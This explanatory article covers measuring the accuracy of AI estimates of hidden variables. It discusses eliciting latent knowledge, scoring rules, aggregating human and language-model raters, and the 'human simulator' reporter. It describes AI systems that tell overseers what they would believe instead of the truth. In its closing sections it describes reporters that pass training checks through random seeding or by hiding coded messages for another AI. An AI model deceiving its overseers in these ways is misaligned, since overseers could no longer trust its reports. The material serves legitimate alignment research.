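# Accuracy of AI estimates of hidden variables, measured against true values

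## What it means for an estimate of a hidden variable to be accurate

A hidden variable is a quantity that whoever is asking about it cannot observe and has to infer. People often ask AI systems about hidden variables, such as whether a program has a subtle bug, what the weather was like at an unmanned station, or how somebody feels. An estimate of a hidden variable is accurate to the degree that it matches the true value, regardless of what anyone believes that value to be. People who cannot observe the variable can only compare the AI's estimate with their own, so they can measure whether the two estimates agree but not whether the AI's is accurate.

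*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with the example of a diamond in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge whether the result looks good in the predicted footage. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage.

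Some actions that lead to good-looking footage are bad. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted footage looks fine in either case. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly get the footage from a tampered camera right unless its computation accounted for the tampering. So they want to add a reporter, a part of the system that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions, and ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

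The hidden variable, Y, is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not. The human estimate is the value a person assigns to Y from the evidence they see, which here is the footage and a list of actions too complicated to follow. The overseer is the person, panel, or other program that scores the AI's answers. A case is misleading when the evidence the overseer sees points to the wrong value, as with the fake diamond. A reference measurement is the best available measurement of the true value, such as opening the vault and testing the stone. It is used to score estimates and must be kept out of training, or the AI may learn to predict the measurement instead of Y.

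Accuracy is how well the AI's estimates match true values, and agreement is how well they match human estimates. The two scores differ only where the human is mistaken, which is also where the vault's owner most needs help.

### Hidden from whom

Whether a variable is hidden depends on which decision is being considered. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows showing what depends on what and separate nodes for decisions and rewards. A variable is observable at a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision. Otherwise it is latent, the paper's word for hidden. The same variable can therefore be hidden from one party but observable to another, or hidden at first and observable later.

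The discovery of Neptune is a historical example. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and approximate position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Neptune remained a hidden variable until September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle saw it through a better telescope. His observation was the reference measurement, and it showed that the astronomers' estimate of the position was off by about one degree.

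A telescope provides extra data, but Friedl and colleagues also describe a case without any, in which a drone streams its camera and LiDAR (laser distance readings) to a human operator. Drone and operator receive identical data, and the size and shape of the surrounding objects are hidden from both. The drone's AI can interpret the laser points, but the operator can't. The SmartVault resembles the drone more than the telescope, because the people who judge the footage may see everything that goes into the predictor, and the AI's advantage is in what it can infer from that data.

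The AI and the person asking may both be unable to observe the variable directly, so a definition of "hidden" has to specify whom the variable is hidden from. Friedl and colleagues note that the 2021 report left this open, and they define it as hidden from the person asking. This choice matters in training, where developers can base a score only on what they observe. The score therefore cannot depend directly on the true value of a variable hidden from them.

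### Truthful answers and honest answers

An AI can give a false answer because it is mistaken, or because it reports something other than its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues separate these with two definitions. An answer "Y = y" is truthful if and only if Y really equals y. It is honest if and only if y is the most probable value of Y according to the AI's own model of the world, given what the AI observes. In symbols, with Pr_A for the probabilities in the AI's model, the answer y is honest when

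Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ.

Truthfulness depends on the world alone. Honesty depends on the AI's picture of the world, which may be wrong.

The running example is an AI that reads reports from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The station doesn't record sunshine, so sunshine is hidden from both the AI and its developers, but the AI can guess at it because sunshine affects the station's instruments. In the example, the anemometer, which measures wind, jams and shows "no wind" every day. The AI learns of the jam and, if its score depends on the actual weather, stops repeating the instrument's reading. It instead answers from how windy such days usually are and from the measurements that still work.

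An answer can meet one definition and not the other, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose a gale is blowing, but the report reads "no wind" and the AI has no sign of the jam. If it answers "no wind", its answer is honest but false. Now suppose the AI knows about the jam and thinks wind is more likely than calm, but answers "no wind" anyway because the overseer is reading the same report. If the day happens to be calm, the answer is truthful but dishonest. Over many days this policy will do badly on accuracy, but it can't be detected from any single answer.

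Friedl and colleagues illustrate honest mistakes with a football referee who relies on linesmen. In the first version, the linesmen are right 99% of the time, and the referee repeats a call that happens to be wrong. Nobody in his position could have done better. In the second, the linesmen are never wrong, but the referee believes they took bribes and overrules a correct call. He is honest both times, but he lacks information in the first version and a sound model of the world in the second.

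The gap closes when both defects are absent. The paper proves that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent that is in a position to guess the variable Y correctly will be honest exactly when it is truthful. To be "in a position to guess" Y, the agent must have observations that single out one value that is almost always the true one, which the paper shows is equivalent to the evidence giving that value a probability of 1. The referee whose linesmen are 99% accurate does not meet this condition. For a great many hidden variables, then, even a very capable and perfectly honest AI will sometimes be wrong, so it makes more sense to measure its accuracy than to demand that it never err.

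Other papers use "honest", "truthful" and "accurate" less consistently. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a whole system honest if it avoids asserting what it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure to lie, what it answers when asked neutrally, and the truth. It treats a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief, and defines honesty as the match between statement and belief and accuracy as the match between belief and truth.

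Their results suggest that the distinction between accuracy and honesty matters in practice. Across 27 language models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty, if anything, fell (−0.60). These figures cover only models from early 2025 or before. The questions also concerned facts that anyone can look up, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For a hidden variable, one could still compare a model's statements with its neutral answers to check honesty, but one could not check accuracy without a known true value.

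Researchers can score the accuracy of an AI's estimate by comparing it with the true value, without a theory of machine belief. Measuring honesty does require knowing what the AI believes, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

### Scoring a probability

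A best guess leaves out how likely the AI thinks it is to be true. The owner of the diamond would act differently on a 51% chance that it is gone than on a 99% chance, but the best guess in both cases is "gone". An AI that reports probabilities is more useful, but a badly chosen score gives the AI a reason to report something other than its real probability.

Weather forecasters met this long ago. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters could end up "hedging" or "playing the system": it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. His remedy was a squared error. For a yes-or-no variable, let r be the reported probability that Y = 1 and let y be what Y turns out to be, 1 or 0. The Brier loss is

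(r − y)²

and lower is better. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his own figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

To see why it works, suppose the forecaster's real probability for Y = 1 is q. The loss that the forecaster should expect from reporting r is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the real probability is the only best report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

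Squaring the error matters because the plain distance |r − y| can reward a false report. With q = 0.2, the expected distance is 0.2 + 0.6r, which is lowest at r = 0, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 does best by reporting 0. The zero-one score gives credit when the value that the forecast rated most probable turns out to be true. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper. Reports of 0.2 and 0.4 receive the same score because both make 0 the likelier value, so the score does not distinguish a confident guess from an uncertain one. It corresponds to an honest best guess in the sense of Friedl and colleagues.

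The Brier loss also penalizes forecasts that match the overall frequency of an event but don't distinguish the occasions when it happens from those when it doesn't. In an example of Brier's, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. Someone who said "30%" every time would match the overall frequency exactly and score 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which gave higher probabilities on the occasions when it rained, scored 0.19.

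*ConfidenceBench* (2026) applies the same rule to language models, scoring how confident they say they are in their answers to multiple-choice questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used proper scores, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, as training rewards, and the trained models had lower Brier losses than the base model on 965 held-out questions. Forecasting questions are convenient to score because their answers eventually become known and can be used as y.

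For the diamond nobody has y. What the overseer has is a label, the value that a person wrote down after watching the footage. Suppose that the AI gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.2, because the plan contains steps that usually end with the stone gone, and suppose that the footage will look perfect, so the human is certain to label the case 1. (These figures, like those in the next example, are illustrative.)

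| Report r | Expected loss against the truth | Loss against the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

The best report is 0.2 if reports are scored against the true value, but 1 if they are scored against the label. Scoring against the label therefore penalizes an AI that reports 0.2.

The scoring rule is still strictly proper here, so it rewards the AI for reporting its real probability for whichever variable is used as y. If y is a human's label, the AI's best report is its probability that the human will say 1. Had the AI thought the human 70% likely to say 1, its best report would have been 0.7, however likely it thought the diamond was to be there. "The diamond is there" and "someone recorded that the diamond is there" are different propositions, and a score for one is at best a proxy for a score for the other. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*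 (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this distinction into the training data. The system would store most text as a record that someone claimed x, and would treat x as a separate variable whose truth it has to infer.

### How agreement can rank two estimators wrongly

A human's answers can be a poor stand-in for the true values even when the human is usually right. Suppose a human is right about a yes-or-no variable in 90% of cases. One AI estimator is right in 98% of cases, and its errors are independent of the human's. Another copies the human, so it scores higher when measured against the human's answers, although it is right in only 90% of cases.

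The copier agrees with the human in 100% of cases and is right in 90%. The independent estimator is right in 98%. It agrees with the human when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its agreement rate is therefore 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884, or 88.4%. An overseer who ranks the two by agreement will place the copier more than eleven points ahead, although it makes five times as many errors.

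Counting 1,000 cases shows where the difference comes from.

| | Right where the human is right (900 cases) | Right where the human is wrong (100 cases) | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimator | 882 | 98 | 98% | 88.4% |
| Copier | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The independent estimator disagrees with the human 116 times, and the human is wrong in 98 of those cases. An overseer who assumes that every disagreement is the AI's mistake is therefore wrong in about 84% of these cases.

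The ranking holds even if the estimators' errors are not independent, as real estimators' errors seldom are. The better estimator's agreement with the human would rise to 92% if all 20 of its errors fell among the cases the human gets wrong, and would be 88% if none did. Even an estimator that was never wrong would agree with this human only 90% of the time. Greater accuracy cannot raise an estimator's agreement above the copier's, because the only way to reach 100% is to repeat the human's mistakes.

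Testing only on cases where people can be sure of the answer can also favour the worse estimator. Suppose an overseer who is worried about bad labels tests both estimators only on such cases, which here are the 900 that the human gets right. All the labels are now correct, but the copier still scores higher, 100% to 98%. The better estimator outperforms the copier only on the 100 misleading cases, and the overseer has no correct labels for those.

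This raises two questions. The first is what an AI learns when its training rewards agreement. It could become a direct translator, which states what the system has inferred about the world, or a human simulator, which states what a person would conclude from the footage. The second is how to measure accuracy when people cannot check the answer. The example stipulated that one estimator was right 98% of the time. For a real hidden variable, someone would have to measure that figure, and it would depend on the cases that people get wrong.

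## The case for scoring AI against human estimates

The overseer in the last example ranked the estimators wrongly by treating one person's answers as the truth. In practice, developers collect labels from many people, often in enormous quantities. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, which contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 online workers. Reference measurements on that scale don't exist for most hidden variables. Someone can open a vault or test a stone to check one estimate, but an AI in training may answer millions of questions, and without human estimates most of its answers would get no score.

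For some variables, human judgement is part of the truth. Whether a remark is offensive to its readers depends on how they take it, so the reference measurement for the share who would take offence is a survey of a random sample of them. If 100 readers answer sincerely, the standard error is at most five percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a well-defined, objective truth does not always exist, and give sentiment analysis, artistic evaluation and medical diagnosis as examples. Diagnosis fits only in part, since a tumour may be malignant whatever doctors think.

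### Averaging many raters

When a true value exists independently of raters' opinions, the argument for human estimates is that raters' mistakes tend to cancel out. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that a crowd's collective guess at the weight of an ox was accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet had shown in 1785 that, on yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of a majority rises towards 100% as voters are added, provided voters are right more often than not and err independently.

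Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

So the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. With five such raters it would be right in 94.2%, and with nine in 98.0%. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on building training data from many unreliable sources, gives an upper bound on the error that falls exponentially with the number of raters if their average accuracy is above one half. A developer can therefore improve accuracy by hiring more mediocre raters, even if none of them is excellent.

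### Estimating the truth without observing it

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight, so two careless raters can outvote a careful one. Weighting raters by their accuracy would help, but measuring accuracy seems to require the true values. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' accuracy without the true values for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently and nobody knows who is right.

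*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) sets out the model in modern notation. Each item i, such as a patient, has an unknown true class zᵢ, and a share πₖ of all items belongs to class k. Each rater j has an error table θⱼ, whose entry θⱼ(k, k′) is the probability that the rater answers k′ when the true class is k. A perfect rater's table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Because the table has a row for each true class, it can distinguish a doctor who misses illness from one who diagnoses it in healthy patients.

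The model assumes that raters err independently given the truth. Once the true class is fixed, learning that one rater got the item wrong tells you nothing about whether another did. That allows the probabilities to be multiplied. If yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer on item i, then

Pr(zᵢ = k | ratings) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ).

For example, suppose a variable is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". One rater, who is right 95% of the time, says "no", and two raters, who are each right 60% of the time, say "yes". The numerator is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076 for "no" and 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009 for "yes". The probability of "no" is therefore 0.076 / 0.085, or about 89%, although the majority said "yes".

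Nobody knows the error tables at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the truth:

1. Make a first guess at each item's true class, for instance by using the share of votes for each class as its probability.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were correct, and count how common each class is and how often each rater gives each answer.
3. Put the resulting tables into the formula to get new probabilities for every item.
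4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure, expectation–maximization (EM), "slow but sure". Pullin and colleagues warn that it often estimates raters' error rates as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their version starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time.

The information about accuracy comes from how often raters agree with each other. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, use a simple version for yes-or-no questions. Code each answer and the truth as +1 or −1, and let aⱼ be the average of rater j's answer multiplied by the truth. A rater who is right with probability p has a = 2p − 1. If errors are independent and equally likely for both true values, the average product of two raters' answers, Eᵢⱼ, equals aᵢaⱼ. Anyone can compute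 that product from the ratings alone. Three raters give three products, which is enough to solve for each rater's accuracy:

|a₁| = √(E₁₂ E₁₃ / E₂₃).

Any two of the three 80% raters agree 68% of the time, so each product averages 0.36. The formula then gives a = 0.6, and so p = 80%, without using any true values. It can't determine the sign of a, because three raters who were right only 20% of the time would agree just as often. The estimate therefore depends on assuming that the raters do better than chance.

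### When raters share a mistake

Now suppose that a shared cue, such as a convincing fake diamond, misleads all three raters in 10% of cases. In the other 90% they are right 80% of the time, independently, as before. The majority's accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.896, or 80.6%. Nine raters would reach 88.2%, and no number of raters could get above 90%, because they are all wrong in the misleading cases.

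The Dawid–Skene model doesn't solve this, and its own estimates become misleading. Each rater is now right only 72% of the time, but pairs of raters agree 71.2% of the time, up from 68%, because they agree whenever the cue misleads them both. The model infers from this agreement that each rater is 82.6% accurate. When all three raters agree, it gives their answer a 99% probability of being correct, but they are right in only 81% of those cases.

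More ratings would not reveal the error. If the two true values are equally common and the cue is equally likely to mislead on either one, these raters produce each pattern of answers exactly as often as three independent raters with an accuracy of 82.6% would. No analysis of the ratings alone can distinguish the two situations, but comparing the ratings with the true values in a few known cases could.

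With more raters, dependence can be detectable in the data, and statisticians have tried to correct for it. Chen and colleagues show that unmodelled dependence between sources makes the accuracy estimates inconsistent, meaning they can converge on a wrong value however much unlabelled data there is. The bound on this bias grows with the number of dependent pairs relative to the number of sources. Their correction computes each source's accuracy from many different trios and takes the median, which works if few enough pairs are dependent. In a test on real data, the correction raised the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 the best) from 64.81 to 68.12, a little less than half of the way to the 71.79 achieved with the same amount of labelled data. The correction would not help if a cue misled every rater, since every pair would then be dependent.

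Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without a perfect test for comparison. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for dependence: the tests may measure the same biomarker, or they may all be worse at detecting mild cases. To correct for it, the analyst has to know which tests depend on each other. For human raters, a hard item can have the same effect as a mild case of disease. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, therefore add each item's difficulty to the Dawid–Skene model.

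An overseer who has only fallible raters should probably pool them even when their errors are dependent, but treat the resulting accuracy figures with suspicion. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

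### Language models as raters

Developers now also use language models as raters, and often use several at once in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. The evidence so far mostly contradicts this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

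Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others. A judge model marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. These results show, in real models, the same bias that favoured the copier over the better estimator.

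One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent raters a panel is worth. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The majority vote was right in 72.0% of cases, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene model was right in 70.7% of cases, slightly fewer than a plain majority vote. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

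Kohli used the majority label of 100 human annotators as the reference, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be cases where the annotators were wrong. Annotator mistakes can't explain all of the correlation, because it was slightly higher (0.44) on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance. Kohli's estimate that panels of ten annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes seems to favour human raters, but it leaves out any mistake shared by most of the annotators, because their majority label counts as the right answer.

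The problem remains with newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested panels on 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. Results for three of the panels show that a more independent panel can be less accurate.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
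| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The five small models and six frontier models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models made the best panel because each was very accurate, but together they were worth little more than one judge, so their agreement adds little evidence. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to return a probability for each option, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

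*JABER* (2026) lists several newer methods that model the dependence directly. One of them, CARE, is designed to separate the quality of an answer from factors that influence several judges at once. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit, but did not test CARE. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. That is sound advice where trusted examples exist, but it implies that agreement among raters cannot by itself show that they are accurate.

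### Agreement with experts on facial emotion

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, October 2026) re-examined a test that scored AI against human estimates of emotion in 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. The test's creators had concluded that vision-language models, which take both images and text, were on average not dependably better than random guessing.

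Hallmen and colleagues suspected a flaw in how the test collected the models' answers. One of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected only three had to add 22 more. They kept the portraits and the expert ratings, but asked eleven models a separate question for each emotion ("Does this face express X?") and used the probability each model assigned to "yes". They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

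On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. The models' average agreement with an expert was 0.425 based on their written ratings and 0.553 based on the probabilities. With the probabilities, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did.

Averaging could explain the models' results even if they don't read faces better than experts do. The mean of three experts' ratings agreed with the fourth expert's at 0.563, also well above 0.468, because averaging removes much of each expert's individual noise. A model that has learned how a typical observer rates a face should have the same advantage over any single expert. Compared with the three-expert mean, only one of the eleven models was significantly better and six were significantly worse.

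The result is good evidence that the models can predict how experts will rate a face, and that the earlier test underestimated them. If the hidden variable is how a face looks to observers, the result comes close to measuring accuracy. It provides no evidence about how accurately the models estimate what a person feels, which researchers would need something like self-reports to test. Hallmen and colleagues state that the ratings record perceived expressions, "not what anyone felt", and the portraits do not show real people, so there were no feelings to estimate.

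They also tried 2,052 photographs of real people posing six expressions, where the correct answer was the expression the person had posed. Using probabilities raised accuracy by only three percentage points on average, and lowered it slightly when they left out the neutral expression. This task had a single right answer and no intensity scale, so it does not test most of what improved on the portraits. But it shows that a large gain in agreement on one test may not bring a large gain in accuracy on another.

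### Which errors do no harm

Human mistakes need not spoil the score. Suppose that a human is wrong in 10% of cases, as in the earlier comparison with the copier, but that the errors are random and have nothing to do with the case. If the AI gives Y = 1 a probability of q, its probability that the human will say 1 is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

This is above one half exactly when q is. An AI trained to predict the labels will therefore give the same best guess as one trained on the true values, and anyone who knows the human's error rate can recover q. Scoring against the labels also ranks estimators correctly. Nobody can build the copier, because nobody can predict which cases the human will get wrong, so an AI can expect the highest agreement with the human by always giving the true answer.

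Scoring against human estimates works when the raters' errors are independent given the true value, and the AI can neither learn those errors nor cause them. Even a large panel fails this condition if a cue that the AI can recognize misleads most of the raters, because the AI then scores better by predicting their mistake than by estimating the true value. The SmartVault can fail it too, because every rater watches the same footage and the AI's actions can change what the camera shows.

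## Why a trained AI may report what its overseer would believe

The SmartVault's reporter only answers questions, while other parts of the system choose the plan. It therefore can't cause people's errors, but it might still learn to repeat them. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could happen even if people made no mistakes in its training data.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Developers can only train the reporter on questions whose answers they know, so the obvious plan is to train it on easy cases and hope it generalizes. A weak AI first runs the vault, using plans simple enough for people to follow from the footage and the list of actions. Some of these plans involve tampering with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. Later, a stronger AI takes over with plans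 that nobody can follow, and the developers rely on the reporter to keep answering correctly.

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. It also specifies the probability of each node's values given the nodes that point to it. A node could represent, for example, whether the diamond is present or the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the footage so far and the planned actions to their known values, then computes probabilities for the other nodes, including those for future footage. Christiano and colleagues suppose that people also reason with a Bayesian network, but one with different nodes. A person infers the values of those nodes from the footage and the actions, then uses them to answer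 questions.

The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into the person's terms. For example, the person might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for each point in space, and each node records what is at that point. The direct translator would search those nodes for the diamond and report which of the person's values matches its location.

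The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage, including the footage that the predictor expects, and gives that conclusion as its answer. It uses almost nothing else that the predictor has computed. The direct translator instead gives the answer that a person should believe.

The answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" show where this matters.

| Case | What the footage shows | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
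|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (in training) | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain theft (in training) | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Theft with clumsy tampering (in training) | A screen sliding in front of the camera | No | No | No |
| Theft with skilled tampering (after training) | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same loss. Even if a developer checked a million more answers on the same kind of data and found every one correct, they would not know which reporter the training had produced.

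If people make mistakes in the training data, the simulator fits the data better than the direct translator. Suppose that people label 100,000 cases and a convincing cue misleads them in 100. The simulator matches all 100,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 99,900. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because removing them all would only make the two fit equally well.

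They also set aside answers that are merely debatable. A reporter counts as having failed only if the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong, and the system's own predictions depend on the truth. For example, a reporter that says the diamond is in the room has failed by this standard if the predictor expects to see a diamond only because the plan puts a fake there. An AI whose concepts don't match ours at all is a separate problem.

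### Which reporter is easier to learn

When two reporters fit the data equally well, training methods usually favour the one that is simpler in some sense, so it matters how much information each reporter takes to specify.

The direct translator may be simpler than the simulator when the predictor represents the world much as a person does, but it may become more complex as the two models diverge. The simulator needs a complete model of how a person understands the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. Developers could try to favor the direct translator by penalizing complexity, for example with weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. But the direct translator grows with the distance between the human's model and the predictor's, while the simulator's size depends only on the human's model. For example, counting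 the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields.

The simulator may also be able to reuse the predictor's model of people. A predictor that forecasts what will happen in a building with people in it has to forecast the people too, so its computation may already cover how they would react to the footage. The simulator then only has to locate the part of the predictor that computes what someone would say or what label they would write down. This doesn't make the direct translator any simpler, because it still has to specify what "diamond" and "in the room" correspond to.

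Some invented figures show how the predictor can affect which reporter is simpler. Suppose a person's model takes 20,000 bits to describe from scratch, and translating from a small predictor takes 5,000. The direct translator is then simpler by 15,000 bits. If translating from a larger predictor took 50,000 bits, the simulator would be simpler by 30,000. If that predictor already contained a model of people, and the simulator needed only 1,000 bits to point to it, the gap would widen to 49,000. If every extra bit halved a solution's chances, a gap of only 20 bits would make one reporter about a million times as likely as the other. But gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, doesn't work by counting bits, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter it would find.

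A penalty on computing time might favour the direct translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work in figuring out what is going on, while the simulator has to infer everything again from the footage. The penalty would fail if inference in the human's model takes fairly little computation, since that amount stays fixed while looking things up in a predictor with, say, 10¹³ nodes could take a lot. Harder training cases would not automatically help, because neither reporter could handle some of them, such as an encrypted message. Even so, Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the one about complexity, because they could not rule out a set of training cases in which simulating a person would always be slower.

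Another idea is a penalty based on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes events first and the final footage of them last. A reporter that relies on the footage therefore looks suspicious, so developers could penalize reporters for using results that come late.

A careful robber defeats this penalty. The robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be safe, because the robber may still back out. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can conclude either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so answers earlier than the direct translator. The penalty therefore favours this reporter, even though it is wrong whenever the robber takes the diamond.

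### Fixes that a bad reporter can satisfy

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the 2021 report, offered prizes for methods that would produce a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") sorts about 90% of the proposals into families and gives a counterexample to each, describing a possible system in which the method would still produce a bad reporter.

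Several entrants began from two situations with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the footage stays the same.

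The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number a computer uses to start a sequence of random choices. Suppose people who saw certain footage would think the diamond had a 95% chance of being real and a 5% chance of being fake. The reporter picks a meaningless feature of the predictor's state, such as the last digits of one activation (the output of one unit in the network), and answers "fake" for 5% of the possible values and "real" for the rest. Its answers vary with the state, as the reward requires, but the variation is unrelated to the diamond. The reporter still does well in training, because people are almost certain of the answers to easy questions, so random choices from their beliefs nearly always match the labels.

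Random variation in the reporter's answers is useless, which suggests rewarding the reporter only if a second AI can use those answers. In the most common version, the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations from them. If it has limited computing power, it can't decode answers that depend on a seed in some complicated way, and the direct translator's answers would seem much more useful for this.

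But a reporter can make its answers useful to another AI without making them true. It could convey information through its choice of words, for instance by alternating between "yes" and "yes, it is". If developers allowed only fixed answers, the reporter could use questions that the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, and give answers that the second AI has learned to read as a code. Developers could drop irrelevant questions too, but they can't drop the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera, which people often can't settle from the footage either. The reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only in this last way, because it had to make a new pessimistic assumption to defeat them.

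Another prize-winning idea was to require continuity. In one example, a robber repeatedly steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each further attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of a high-speed camera. The direct translator reports a theft all ten times. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then switches to "safe", although the tenth attempt is almost the same as the ninth. Developers could penalize a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's state has barely changed.

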